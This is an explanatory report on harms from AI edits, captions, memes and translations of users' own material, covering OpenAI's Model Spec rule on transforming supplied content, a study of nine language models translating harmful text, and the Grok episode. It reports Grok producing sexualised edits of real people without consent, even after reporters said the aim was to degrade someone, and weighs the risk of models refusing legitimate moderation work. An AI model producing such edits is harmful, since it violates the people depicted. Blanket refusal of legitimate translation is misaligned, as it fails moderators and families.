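# Harmful Results from Ordinary AI Edits, Captions, Memes and Style Changes to Users' Own Material

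## What transformation tasks are and how they can do harm

A transformation task is a request to an AI system to change, describe or restyle material that the user already has. The user supplies a picture or a text (the source) and an instruction, often one short sentence. When the source is a picture, the task is usually called instruction-based image editing. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a process that takes a source image and a text instruction and produces an edited image. Most of the basic operations it lists are routine, such as removing an object, changing the light or the season, smoothing skin in a portrait, or repairing a blurred photo.

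Four such tasks are common with pictures. In image editing, someone wants a dim photograph of a birthday dinner brightened. In captioning, a shop owner wants a one-line description under a product photo. In meme generation, a cat owner wants a joke across a picture of the cat staring at an empty bowl. In style transfer, a parent wants the school football team redrawn as a cartoon. These tasks overlap. Zang and colleagues classify style transfer as editing, and a meme usually combines a caption with an edit. Similar tasks for text include translating a landlord's letter, summarising a long email thread and polishing a job application.

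An instruction's meaning depends on the source material. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) presents an image editor from Black Forest Labs. In one demonstration, the source is a photo of a woman with something covering her face, and the instruction is "remove the thing from her face". If the thing had been a veil, or a scarf that a protester wore to avoid being recognised, the same instruction would have meant something quite different.

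A request is benign-seeming when its words alone, read without the source, break no usual content rule. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, built a test of commercial editors around such requests. They point out that when a user uploads a violent picture and asks for better image quality, the instruction alone doesn't show whether the request is safe. They sort instructions into neutral ones (brighten, crop, improve the quality), risk-reducing ones (obscure or anonymise something sensitive) and ones with unsafe intent (amplify or redistribute harmful content). The neutral and risk-reducing kinds are benign-seeming, but openly hostile wording is not. For example, the sample blocked request in OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, is for a poster "humiliating my coworker with insulting captions".

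### How an editor makes the new picture

Older photo software adjusts existing pixels. A brightness slider, for example, raises their values without moving the face in the photo. Batifol and colleagues contrast such software with generative editors, which synthesise content. The user of a generative editor gets back a new picture that resembles the old one.

*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a recent system in enough detail to trace an edit from start to finish. A language model may first rewrite the user's instruction, so the image generator does not always receive the user's own words. The Qwen system has a module for this, and OpenAI tells programmers that its chat models automatically revise a prompt before passing it to the image tool. After any rewriting, the edit takes four steps.

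1. Encoding. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes pictures as input) processes the photo and the instruction together, so that a phrase like "the man on the left" attaches to a particular man. *VIBE* (2026), which describes a smaller editor, gives the reason: a component that gets only the words has no means of interpreting them against the picture. Separately, an autoencoder compresses the photo into a coarse grid of numbers. Each block of 16 by 16 pixels, which holds 768 colour values, becomes one cell of 64 numbers. A face 32 pixels wide at the back of a crowd shrinks to about four cells.
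2. Combining. The system joins the compressed photo and the encoded instruction into one sequence. According to the team's earlier *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the vision-language encoding helps the model follow the instruction, while the compressed copy helps it keep the look of the source.
3. Generating. The main network starts from a grid of random noise and clears the noise away over a number of steps, 40 in one version of Qwen-Image-2.0. The joined sequence steers every step.
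4. Decoding. The autoencoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

Batifol and colleagues describe mathematically how their editor generates a picture. In training, the network receives mixtures z_t = (1 − t)x + tε, where x is the correct edited picture in compressed form, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). It learns to predict ε − x, the direction from picture to noise. To produce an edit, the system starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. The network approximates a probability distribution p(x | y, c) over whole pictures x, given the source y and the instruction c. This expression does not separate the part of the picture the user wanted to change from the rest.

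### Why unmentioned parts change, and what a mask does

The model therefore generates every region again from noise, and a face in the corner stays the same only to the extent that the model reproduces it. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, Mao, Cai and colleagues (2025) attribute unintended changes to removing noise from the whole picture at once, which ties the edited region to everything around it.

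Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, isolated the effect by telling four editors to change nothing, ten times in a row, using each output as the next input. A perfect editor would return the original. On photographs of living creatures, structural similarity (1 means identical) after ten rounds was 0.81 for FLUX.2, 0.44 for Qwen Image 2.0, and 0.03 for an editor built on Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers then ran the generating network and the autoencoder in separate loops. The generating network caused most of the drift in tone, style and overall structure, while the autoencoder's repeated compression mainly removed fine detail.

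Most people ask for fewer than ten rounds of edits. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also examined single edits, using 1,053 test cases in which a person had outlined the region that was supposed to change. Outside the outline, pictures from Alibaba's editor Qwen-Image-Edit scored 12.1 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. That figure probably overstates the visible damage, because a slight zoom or shift of the frame lowers the score steeply. On a subset of 160 edits at a larger picture size that suits the editor better, the score rose to 22.3 decibels, an error of about 8 percent, but the editor still redrew regions it had not been asked to change.

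Some of the trouble starts with the instruction, which often doesn't specify where a change should happen or how far it should reach, according to *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026). The same paper reports that edits to hair, age or expression can shift the identity of a face, because those attributes are closely tied to who the person looks like. In an example from *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026), an edit changed a woman's appearance even though the instruction had nothing to do with her. Developers train models to avoid this, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a reward for preserving the identity and structure of regions that the edit should not touch.

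A mask is a map of the pixels that may change. In the strict form that Jiang and colleagues use, software takes the editor's new picture and copies only the masked part onto the source:

result = W × new picture + (1 − W) × source

Here W is 1 inside the permitted region, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along a softened edge. Pixels outside the region stay bit-for-bit identical whatever the editor did, so protection depends on where the mask runs. When software had drawn the masks automatically and a face or printed text was next to them, masked editing still altered the face or text in 48 percent of edits. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* observes that hard borders can also leave visible seams. Some products offer only a looser mask, such as OpenAI's, which the company describes as "guidance" whose exact shape the model may not follow. No mask helps when the user wants the whole picture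 brighter, sharper or in a cartoon style, because the whole picture is then the permitted region.

### How a caption comes about

Captioning goes the other way, from picture to words. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) lists the usual parts: an encoder that extracts features from the picture, an adapter that converts them into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself. *CRoPS* (2026) describes the steps: The picture becomes a series of vision tokens, which are small bundles of numbers. The user's prompt, perhaps "describe this photo", joins them as text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written. It then selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

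Each word in a generated caption depends partly on the picture and partly on the words before it, and the words can outweigh the picture. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) found that the share of weight on the image tends to fall in the deeper layers of the network, and treats this language bias as a source of invented details, or hallucinations. If a caption begins "A man lies on the ground after a", then "fight" is a likely next word in ordinary English, whether or not the photo shows one.

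Translation, summary and polishing use the same word-by-word procedure, but start from the source text instead of a picture. A meme request can use both a language model to write the joke and an image editor to add it to the picture.

### Carried, requested and added harm

Suppose a user has a photograph of a street protest. An injured man sits on the kerb with blood on his face. A woman in a yellow coat is eating a sandwich at the left edge, and other people stand behind them, small and out of focus.

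A user asks a model to brighten a photo of an injured man at a protest, then posts the result, and the man's employer sees it. This is carried harm, which is harm already in the source that a neutral task passes on. The request was unobjectionable, and the model added nothing new to the scene. The edit can still contribute to the harm, because it can produce a new copy that is easier to look at and more likely to spread.

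Now the user asks for a funny caption about the woman with the sandwich, and the model writes a line about dinner and a show. This is requested harm, which arises from the change the user asks for, given the particular source. A similar request would be harmless for a photo of the user's own lunch, but here the caption portrays a stranger as someone who enjoys watching a man bleed. If the user had asked only for a caption and the model had added the mockery unprompted, the harm would belong to the next kind.

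Last, the user asks for a sharper picture. The blurred faces hold too little information to show what these people looked like, so the model fills in plausible features, and one face comes out as a different person's, conceivably someone who wasn't there. Added harm is harm in a change or description that the model introduced without being asked. Such changes can also lean the same way across many pictures. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), for example, measured a drift towards lighter skin.

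A model that did exactly what the instruction asked and nothing else would eliminate added harm. Carried and requested harm would remain, and more capable editing can make them worse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* acknowledges that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes, which are fabricated but lifelike images of real people or events.

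One edit can also involve more than one kind of harm. Suppose the injured man's face was in deep shadow, and brightening the image makes him recognisable for the first time. The change itself exposes him, so this counts as requested harm, even though the instruction was neutral. If the editor also alters his features while lightening the shadows, there is added harm as well.

In this report, a result is offensive when it demeans, ridicules or degrades a person or group. It is deceptive when it would lead an ordinary viewer to believe something false about the person or event it shows, whether or not anyone intended that. The caption about the woman is offensive, and the sharpened face is deceptive. The brightened picture of the injured man is neither, but it may still do the most damage, by exposing him. Content policies use more specific categories. Yang and colleagues, for example, use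 eleven risk categories, including hate, harassment and deception.

### The parties and the limits of the subject

The user supplies the source and the instruction. The developer trains the model, and the platform runs the service through which people use the model or publish its results. When someone edits a photo in ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and platform. When a small company builds an app on OpenAI's programming interface, the company is the platform and OpenAI is the developer. Sometimes there is no platform. Yang and colleagues tested Alibaba's editor both as a commercial service and as a local copy of the openly available model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run.

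The person depicted is often not the user. The woman in the yellow coat never opened the app and cannot see the instruction. She may learn of the caption only once it circulates. In early 2026, many people learned in a similar way that users of xAI's chatbot Grok had altered photographs of them without asking.

Making a picture from text alone is a separate subject, though the same software often does both. In Batifol and colleagues' formula, the source image y may be empty, in which case the network generates from the words. OpenAI lets its model decide during a conversation whether to edit an existing picture or make a new one. The moral difference is larger than the technical one because, without a source, a neutral task has no existing content to carry over and there is no photographed stranger whose face can change by accident. Users can still request pictures of real people by name,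 but then the words of the request identify the target.

This subject also excludes disguised requests, in which a user hides a forbidden request in innocent wording or inside the picture to get it past a filter (any check that can block a request or a result). Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish their everyday requests from a concurrent benchmark of deliberate attacks on editing models. The distinction depends on the user's intent, which a filter cannot observe directly. For example, a user who asks to improve the quality of a violent picture may be acting carelessly or deliberately.

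## Neutral tasks performed on harmful material

Carried harm is easiest to see in text. Suppose a user asks a model to translate a racist leaflet into German. The instruction breaks no rule and the model adds nothing, but the translation is as racist as the original. The developer must decide whether the model should do the task or refuse because of the material. The same decision arises when someone asks an image editor to sharpen a violent photograph.

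### OpenAI's rule on supplied content

OpenAI has published its position on such tasks since 2024 in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The first draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), appeared on 8 May 2024. It set out rules on law-breaking, weapons information, copyright, privacy and content unsuitable for work, but made an exception to all of them. The assistant was to "never refuse" a request to transform or analyse material that the user supplied. The exception applied only if the model added no significant new information and the user supplied the content directly, in a message or an uploaded file, rather than by giving a web address or a book title. The assistant was also to assume that the user had the right to share the material. Read literally, the exception applied however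 harmful the material was.

A major revision of the Model Spec followed on 12 February 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), stressed the freedom to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", alongside guardrails against real harm. The blogger thezvi summarised the new scheme in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The only prohibited content is sexual content involving minors, which the model may not even transform. The model may transform restricted content, such as sensitive personal data and information hazards (for example, instructions for making a weapon), and sensitive content, such as erotica and gore.

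The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), deals with the matter under the heading "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". "Never refuse" is gone. The assistant should now comply with "limited requests" to transform or analyse what the user has provided, even if the result would ordinarily be off limits. The passage mentions translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. It also sets several limits:

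- The model may use only material from the user's own input. It may not fill gaps or guess at missing parts.
- It may not clarify or correct instructions for something harmful or illegal. A model that translates a text about making a drug, for instance, may not repair a mistake in it.
- It may not fetch disallowed content from a link or a title.
- A good cause does not unlock new material, so a researcher can have an existing text translated but cannot have the model write a fresh one.
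- The exception covers information only. The model may not carry out a forbidden action because someone calls it a translation.

The rule comes with two examples. In the first, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the model should translate the questions. In the second, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, and the model should produce it. Elsewhere in the same document, a user asks for the emails, home addresses and other personal details of everyone who works at a company, and the model should decline to share the private ones. The directory and company requests both involve other people's personal details, but only the directory user supplied the data rather than asking the model to find it.

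The ban on sexual content involving minors has no exception for text the user supplies. The model may still discuss the subject in non-graphic educational settings or in accounts of personal harm, so it need not refuse to work on a survivor's non-graphic statement.

It is less clear whether the model should translate hateful or extremist material. The Spec's rules against both come after the heading on sensitive content, which suggests that the transformation rule covers them. But those rules allow such material only in critical, factual or educational settings, and neither mentions translation. All of these rules have "root" authority, the highest level, and the model should default to inaction when two root principles conflict. The model would therefore translate an extremist pamphlet if the transformation rule is read as covering it, but decline if the rules are read as conflicting.

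As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions. The December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18. The August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and a model's own limits. Neither summary mentions the transformation rule, though both refer to small edits without listing them. The rule is also partly an aspiration, since OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 text that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

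### The argument that a transformation adds little

OpenAI gives its reasons alongside the rule. As an argument they run roughly as follows:

1. A user who supplies a text already has it.
2. Transforming it adds little risk, because the model draws only on what the user supplied, and because many simpler tools can translate, spell-check or reformat a text.
3. Refusal would block legitimate work. OpenAI names content moderation and annotation (the labelling of examples). Court translators and people who study extremism have similar needs.
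4. So the model should do the task.

Suppose a woman receives a long, rambling message that threatens her, and she asks for a summary to give to the police. The case for helping her holds because she already has the message, the summary gives the sender nothing, and a refusal would leave her to do an upsetting job alone. The main danger is a bad summary. If the model leaves out the line that names her street, the police may take the message less seriously than they should. The 2024 Spec covered this kind of error in a separate passage, under which the assistant was not to change any aspect of a text without being asked. The 2025 Spec also directs the assistant to try to prevent imminent real-world harm, so a good answer might include the summary and a suggestion to contact the police now.

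The argument is weaker when the task is translating a recruitment pamphlet for a violent group. A user who has a Finnish pamphlet but reads no Finnish learns what it says only from the translation, so the first premise fails for the people who most need a translator. If the user does read Finnish and wants an English version for others, the first premise is true but irrelevant, because the harm would come through the new readers. OpenAI's reasoning fits information hazards such as weapon recipes, which are dangerous because of what the person holding them might do, better than it fits propaganda, which is dangerous because of the people it reaches.

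The availability of other tools is a stronger reason to comply. If free software can translate the pamphlet, one model's refusal will stop few determined propagandists. This reason is weaker when, for example, the pamphlet is in a language that ordinary software handles badly, because a capable model could then make a real difference. Even when refusing would prevent little, the translation can still be harmful.

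The third premise, however, is strongest here. A moderator deciding whether a Finnish post breaks the rules needs an accurate translation, slurs included. A propagandist may send the model the same sentence and the same file.

The argument is weakest when a user asks the model to polish a hateful leaflet. Correcting three misspelt words changes little, and the Spec explicitly allows improvements to grammar. But "polish this" can also mean writing a better opening, smoothing the argument and adopting a tone that respectable readers will tolerate. These changes may persuade people whom the draft would have put off, and that part of the damage is requested harm. Refusing is also less of a loss, because moderators and historians need the leaflet as it stands. The Spec bars the model from "refining dangerous details", which clearly covers fixing a faulty recipe but less clearly covers improving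 a clumsy slogan.

Even a plain change of format can make information easier to use. Phone numbers in a spreadsheet are easier to sort, merge with other lists or load into automatic dialling software than the same numbers scattered through a directory. In OpenAI's alumni example, the output adds no new information, but it is a more usable list of people who had no say in the request. That list would be convenient for a class secretary organising a reunion, and also for a telephone fraudster.

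OpenAI itself does not treat possession as decisive. The Spec forbids the model to transform sexual material involving a child, even when the user already has it and uploads it. The Spec does not explain why possession makes no difference in this case, but a plausible reason is that each new version wrongs the child again, regardless of who has the original. The same reasoning could apply to a text that humiliates a named classmate. The best reason for treating that text differently is probably that the harm is smaller and legitimate uses are more common. That judgement requires weighing harms against benefits, and the fact that the user already has the text does not settle it.

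### What nine language models did

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested how models behave when someone gives them harmful text and an everyday instruction. To get texts that the models had not seen in training, they used a language model without the usual safety training to write 2,500 answers to harmful questions. They kept the 1,357 answers that were flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that sorts text into categories of harm. These averaged about 311 tokens, a little over 200 words.

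The sources fall into ten categories: hate, hate with threats, harassment, harassment with threats, sexual content, violence, graphic violence, and three kinds of self-harm text. The three self-harm categories make up 43 percent of the collection. The researchers left out child sexual abuse material. Two people read a random sample of 400 sources and, after discussing their disagreements, judged every one harmful.

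The researchers then combined each source with nine instructions and gave the combinations to nine language models, each of which produced 12,213 responses. The Moderation API labelled each response as harmful or harmless. The researchers also scored how closely the harmful responses followed the source, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

| Task | Instruction, in brief | Harmful responses, average of nine models | Harmful responses, Qwen3 | Closeness to source |
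|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% | 95.6% | 4.9 |
| Summary | Write a detailed bulleted summary | 40.0% | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Explanation | Explain with examples | 35.2% | 77.2% | 4.9 |
| Story | Write a story based on the text | 32.5% | 39.9% | 4.8 |
| Polishing | Polish the text | 31.9% | 41.6% | 4.9 |
| Extension | Complement and extend the text | 26.8% | 43.3% | 4.8 |
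| Dissemination | Suggest ways to spread the ideas to the public | 14.5% | 20.1% | 4.6 |
| Style writing | Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's tone and style | 9.5% | 2.1% | 3.0 |
| Topic writing | Write posts about the same group on the text's topic | 7.1% | 0.4% | 3.2 |

Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless because none violates OpenAI's usage policy on its own. Only translation, summary and polishing are clearly transformation tasks. Extending a text means adding to it, which the Model Spec forbids when the text is disallowed. Advice on spreading the ideas to the public no longer looks neutral when the ideas are hateful. An average over all nine tasks therefore mixes harm carried over from the user's text with harm from new content and advice.

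The researchers nevertheless used that average to compare models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses in an average of 4.0 of the nine tasks per source, Alibaba's Qwen3 in 3.9, Google's Gemini-3-Pro in 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 3.2. Meta's Llama 3 averaged 0.18, or about one harmful response for every six sources.

The tasks on which a model gives harmful responses matter more than its average. Qwen3 gave harmful responses to almost every translation request, but almost never when asked to write new posts about the invented ethnic group. This is fairly close to OpenAI's rule, under which a model should pass on what the user supplied and write nothing new of the kind. Gemini-3-Pro has a similar average, but it gave harmful responses to 41 percent of the style-writing requests. Those responses scored only 1.8 for closeness to the source, so the model must have supplied much of the content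 itself, which is a worse sign than Qwen3's translations.

The type of source text also made a difference. Averaged across the models, texts with graphic violence led to harmful responses in 4.8 of the nine tasks, sexual texts in 3.5, and hateful texts in 0.9. The models seem to have had much better protection against repeating hateful material than against repeating graphic violence.

Chu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which gave harmful responses in 1.9 tasks per source, and conclude that newer models are not necessarily safer in this respect. But GPT-5.2 may translate and summarise more harmful text because OpenAI wants it to. OpenAI trains its models towards its Model Spec, which it published a month after the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from a lapse in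 safety training. Chu and colleagues suspect a gap in training data. They read 500 entries from a large public set of human preference data and found none that resembled a translation task. Such a gap could explain careless behaviour in some models, but it does little to explain the behaviour of models from a company with a published policy of compliance.

A second experiment tested whether models could notice the problem when told to look for it. The researchers asked six of the models to translate the 94 texts in the hate category, first with an ordinary instruction and then with an added instruction to check the text for violations before starting. Human annotators judged the results. With the check, harmful translations fell below 5 percent for five of the models and from 100 percent to 27.7 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' verdicts also matched their actions in more than 93 percent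 of cases, so a model that called a text harmful usually refused to translate it.

The models can therefore recognise hateful content, but often don't unless prompted. Chu and colleagues describe them as "unwitting accomplices". However, telling a model to look for violations may also imply that it should refuse if it finds any. Since all 94 texts were hateful, a model that refused every translation request would have scored perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how often the same instruction would make models refuse to translate harmless texts or refuse requests from moderators.

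Using machine-written sources seems to have had little effect on the results. The researchers had a model rewrite 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, then tested both versions. Average scores were nearly identical. Qwen3, for example, gave 4.91 harmful responses per real post and 4.97 per rewritten post. The researchers caution that real users may write differently and give more context, so the rates are not estimates of how often harmful responses occur in practice. The tested models are also no longer the newest, as OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026, and none came from Anthropic.

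### Does a faithful translation count as a failure?

The Moderation API had already flagged every source text for its content. A faithful translation contains the same threats or slurs, so an accurate filter should flag it too. A "harmful response" to a translation request is therefore mostly a completed translation, and the 51.2 percent figure shows roughly how often the models translated the text and kept the harm. It can't show that they made anything worse, because the rate for the sources was 100 percent. It also isn't an exact count of completed translations. The API's labels matched those of human annotators on about 81 percent of the responses they checked, so some of the remaining 48.8 percent will be harmful translations that the API missed.

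This matters most where a faithful version protects someone. One of the ten categories covers texts in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm. A father who asks for a translation of such a message from his daughter needs every word of it, but the scoring would count a good translation as a harmful response. The researchers' annotators also found models that declined to translate an original but offered a more polite version, which was still harmful. A polite version might be the worst outcome for the father, since it would look like his daughter's message while understating it.

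Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal does not arise in their data, because the sources are severe violations that should not appear even in an explanatory or educational setting. This is hard to accept, because severe posts are the ones that moderators, police officers and researchers most need to understand. Chu and colleagues do acknowledge that over-refusal could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of what a discriminatory term means.

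The objection about scoring doesn't undermine their main argument, though, because that argument doesn't depend on the model adding anything. In their example, translating an English text on ways to bully people into French adds no ideas, but it could lead to harm in French-speaking communities that the English text would not have reached. If the model should stop, then completing the task faithfully is the failure, and the experiment measures that reasonably well. They disagree with OpenAI about which standard to apply.

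Chu and colleagues base their standard on human translators. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production, even if translating is itself morally neutral. They also mention Tarek Mehanna, an American whom a US court convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda. The case against him included his translation of extremist books and videos into English for a website.

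The comparison shows that people don't always excuse a translator because the words were someone else's. It gives less support to the idea that a model should refuse whenever the text is bad enough. A professional translator usually knows who the client is and can ask what the translation is for, while the models in the experiment had only a text and a one-line instruction. Professionals also routinely translate vile material for courts, newspapers and historians, and a court interpreter who softened a threat would be failing at the job. Harm to the public interest depends on the use as well as the text. Mehanna's case suggests the same, since the charge concerned support for a particular organisation.

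A client turned down by one human translator can explain the purpose of the work to another, but a developer who trains a model to refuse makes that decision for everyone who uses it, including both moderators and propagandists. This is a reason for caution about both blanket refusal and blanket compliance.

Chu and colleagues suggest that a model could look up the translators' code of conduct before translating and then follow its principles. Testing whether this helps would require giving a model the same hateful text with different stated purposes, including a court case or a moderation queue, and counting refusals of legitimate requests as errors.

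## Edits of other people's photographs and the question of consent

A moderator who needs a hateful post translated can explain why, and a good explanation may be enough to justify the request. The user's reasons count for less when the request is to edit a photograph of someone else, because that person may object to the change whatever the reasons are. Suppose a man asks an image editor to put the woman in a photo into a swimsuit. If he runs a swimwear shop and she models for it, the edit is routine. If she is a colleague and he saved her portrait from the company website, most people would call the same edit a violation, and the harm to her is requested harm.

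Consent to being edited is a person's permission for someone to change how a picture shows them. It covers a particular kind of change and a particular audience. A bride who asks for a blemish to be removed hasn't agreed to a slimmer waist, and a man who lets a friend turn a photo of him into a cartoon for a group chat hasn't agreed to its use in an advertisement.

People often infer permission to edit a photo from other permissions that don't include it. Someone who poses for a photo consents to a record of how she looked that day. Someone who posts the photo consents to strangers seeing it. The right to upload it usually comes from the photographer or whoever else holds the rights in the picture. A wedding photographer can own every picture of a wedding without having any guest's permission to alter their clothes in it. OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec told the assistant to assume that users had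 the right to share what they supplied, but this did not settle whether the people pictured had consented to edits.

People often confuse publishing a photo with consenting to edits of it. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) of abusive image requests on the social network X in January 2026, describes sexualised edits of ordinary pictures, such as a woman in a wedding dress or a professional portrait. Some users responded by asking why the woman had posted a photo of herself online. CIR compares this to asking victims of leaked intimate pictures why they sent them.

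Requiring consent for every edit would be too strict, though. Meta's announcement of its image tool, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), suggests erasing a stranger who wandered into the background of a shot, and few strangers would mind. Consent matters more when the edit shows the person doing, wearing or being something new, and it matters most when the new thing is sexual or degrading. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) calls the sexual cases non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, meaning AI-generated sexualised depictions of a person that someone produces or shares without that person's consent. This definition covers an image even if nobody but its maker ever sees it. Many people seem to agree. The paper cites a 2024 survey by Brigham and colleagues in which Americans strongly opposed both creating and sharing such images.

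### One change of clothes in five photographs

Take a request to replace what the person in a photo is wearing. The new outfit might be a raincoat or a bikini.

When users ask for edits to photos of themselves, the request itself expresses consent. People try on coats and haircuts this way, and an adult who wants to see herself in a bikini wrongs nobody. But the software usually cannot identify whose photo it is. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test in which a reporter from The Verge asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the clothing from pictures of himself, and it did. The reporter had consented, but Grok's website did not require an account, so Grok had little basis for distinguishing him from someone with a photo of his neighbour.

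A user who wants to edit a friend's photo can ask the friend first. People who tease each other often guess instead, which is reasonable if the edit adds a raincoat but reckless if it puts the friend in a bikini. Even a friend who agrees may be agreeing only to an edit that the two of them will see.

A user has no such basis for guessing what a stranger would accept, and a stranger's silence about an edit she has never heard of is not agreement. The raincoat edit, if kept private, seems no worse than a daydream or a sketch, which need no permission. But other people can copy a realistic bikini picture and mistake it for a photograph, and the stranger has to rely on the user's discretion without knowing that the picture exists.

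Politicians have a weaker claim to be asked for consent, since political satire would hardly survive if its targets had to approve it. If a minister stayed at the beach during a flood, an edit showing him in swimming trunks at a cabinet meeting is a comment on what he did. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a sexualised image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in which it is harder to find such a comment. Her conduct is a public matter because of her office, but that doesn't justify sexualising her body.

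A parent decides whether a young child's photograph may be edited. That authority covers a pirate costume on a birthday invitation but not a sexualised picture, because parents hold it in order to protect the child. Consent is harder to settle when teenagers post pictures of themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, describes a post in which a young person asked Grok for a harmless edit showing her as a ballerina. Other users then asked for her in a Nazi uniform, as an insulting caricature, and in sexualised clothing and poses, and Grok produced all of them. Even if she was old enough to consent to the ballerina edit, she had not consented to the others.

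### How the Grok episode unfolded

Grok has been part of X since December 2024. Anyone who mentions its account in a reply gets a public answer in the same thread. In late December 2025, X added an "Edit image" button that appeared when a user hovered over a posted picture. On 25 December, Elon Musk, who runs both X and xAI, shared a demonstration in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple (PetaPixel, *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission*, 2025). X did not notify people when strangers edited their pictures, and offered no way to opt out.

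Many early complaints came from artists who didn't want strangers altering their work. One user raised the editing of family photos, but asked about the consent of "the people who shared those images", who are often not the people pictured.

The other route was to tag Grok in a public reply. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions, so they don't show what share of image edits strangers requested. But at least a quarter of all the mentions were requests for images.

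Fontana and colleagues explain that this arrangement mattered because making and spreading a fake intimate picture used to require a suitable tool, a photo of the target, a private place to generate the image and a separate channel for sharing it. On X, the photo was already there, and one reply both made the new picture and published it in the victim's thread.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Musk's picture raised no problem of consent because it was of himself, but many of the people who copied the joke used pictures of somebody else. On 5 January, one woman wrote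 "I didn't give you my permission" about a sexualised picture of herself and demanded its deletion.

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", though a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what a company is doing. X itself focused on users, saying that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and that anyone prompting Grok to make such content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content" (TechSpot, 2026). That position does not address legal pictures made without the consent of the person depicted.

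X then restricted the tool twice. On 8 January according to the New York Times, or 9 January according to most other accounts, it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective". A fee reduces the number of people who can request an edit, but it gives the person depicted no more say than before.

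The measures of 14 January went further. Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) lists three parts:

- X would stop Grok's account from "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for paying users as well.
- It would block all users from generating pictures of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such pictures are illegal.
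- Image creation and editing through Grok's account would remain open only to subscribers.

The new rule restricted types of clothing, regardless of consent. Read literally, it stopped a woman from having Grok's account put her in a bikini in her own photo, but still let a stranger put her in anything that didn't count as revealing. Conger and colleagues similarly found that, after the change, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

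The block on revealing clothing also applied only to Grok's account on X, and the separate Grok app and website continued to generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (20 January 2026) reports that this content could be far more explicit than the results on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. Meanwhile, regulators in several countries had opened investigations, and three Asian governments had temporarily blocked Grok.

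The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photos did not consent. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and invented stories about the people in them. One reporter described a colleague who was ashamed of his body because of childhood abuse and said the aim was to embarrass him, and Grok still made the pictures. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round in late January, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. The drop is small enough to be chance, and Reuters couldn't determine the cause.

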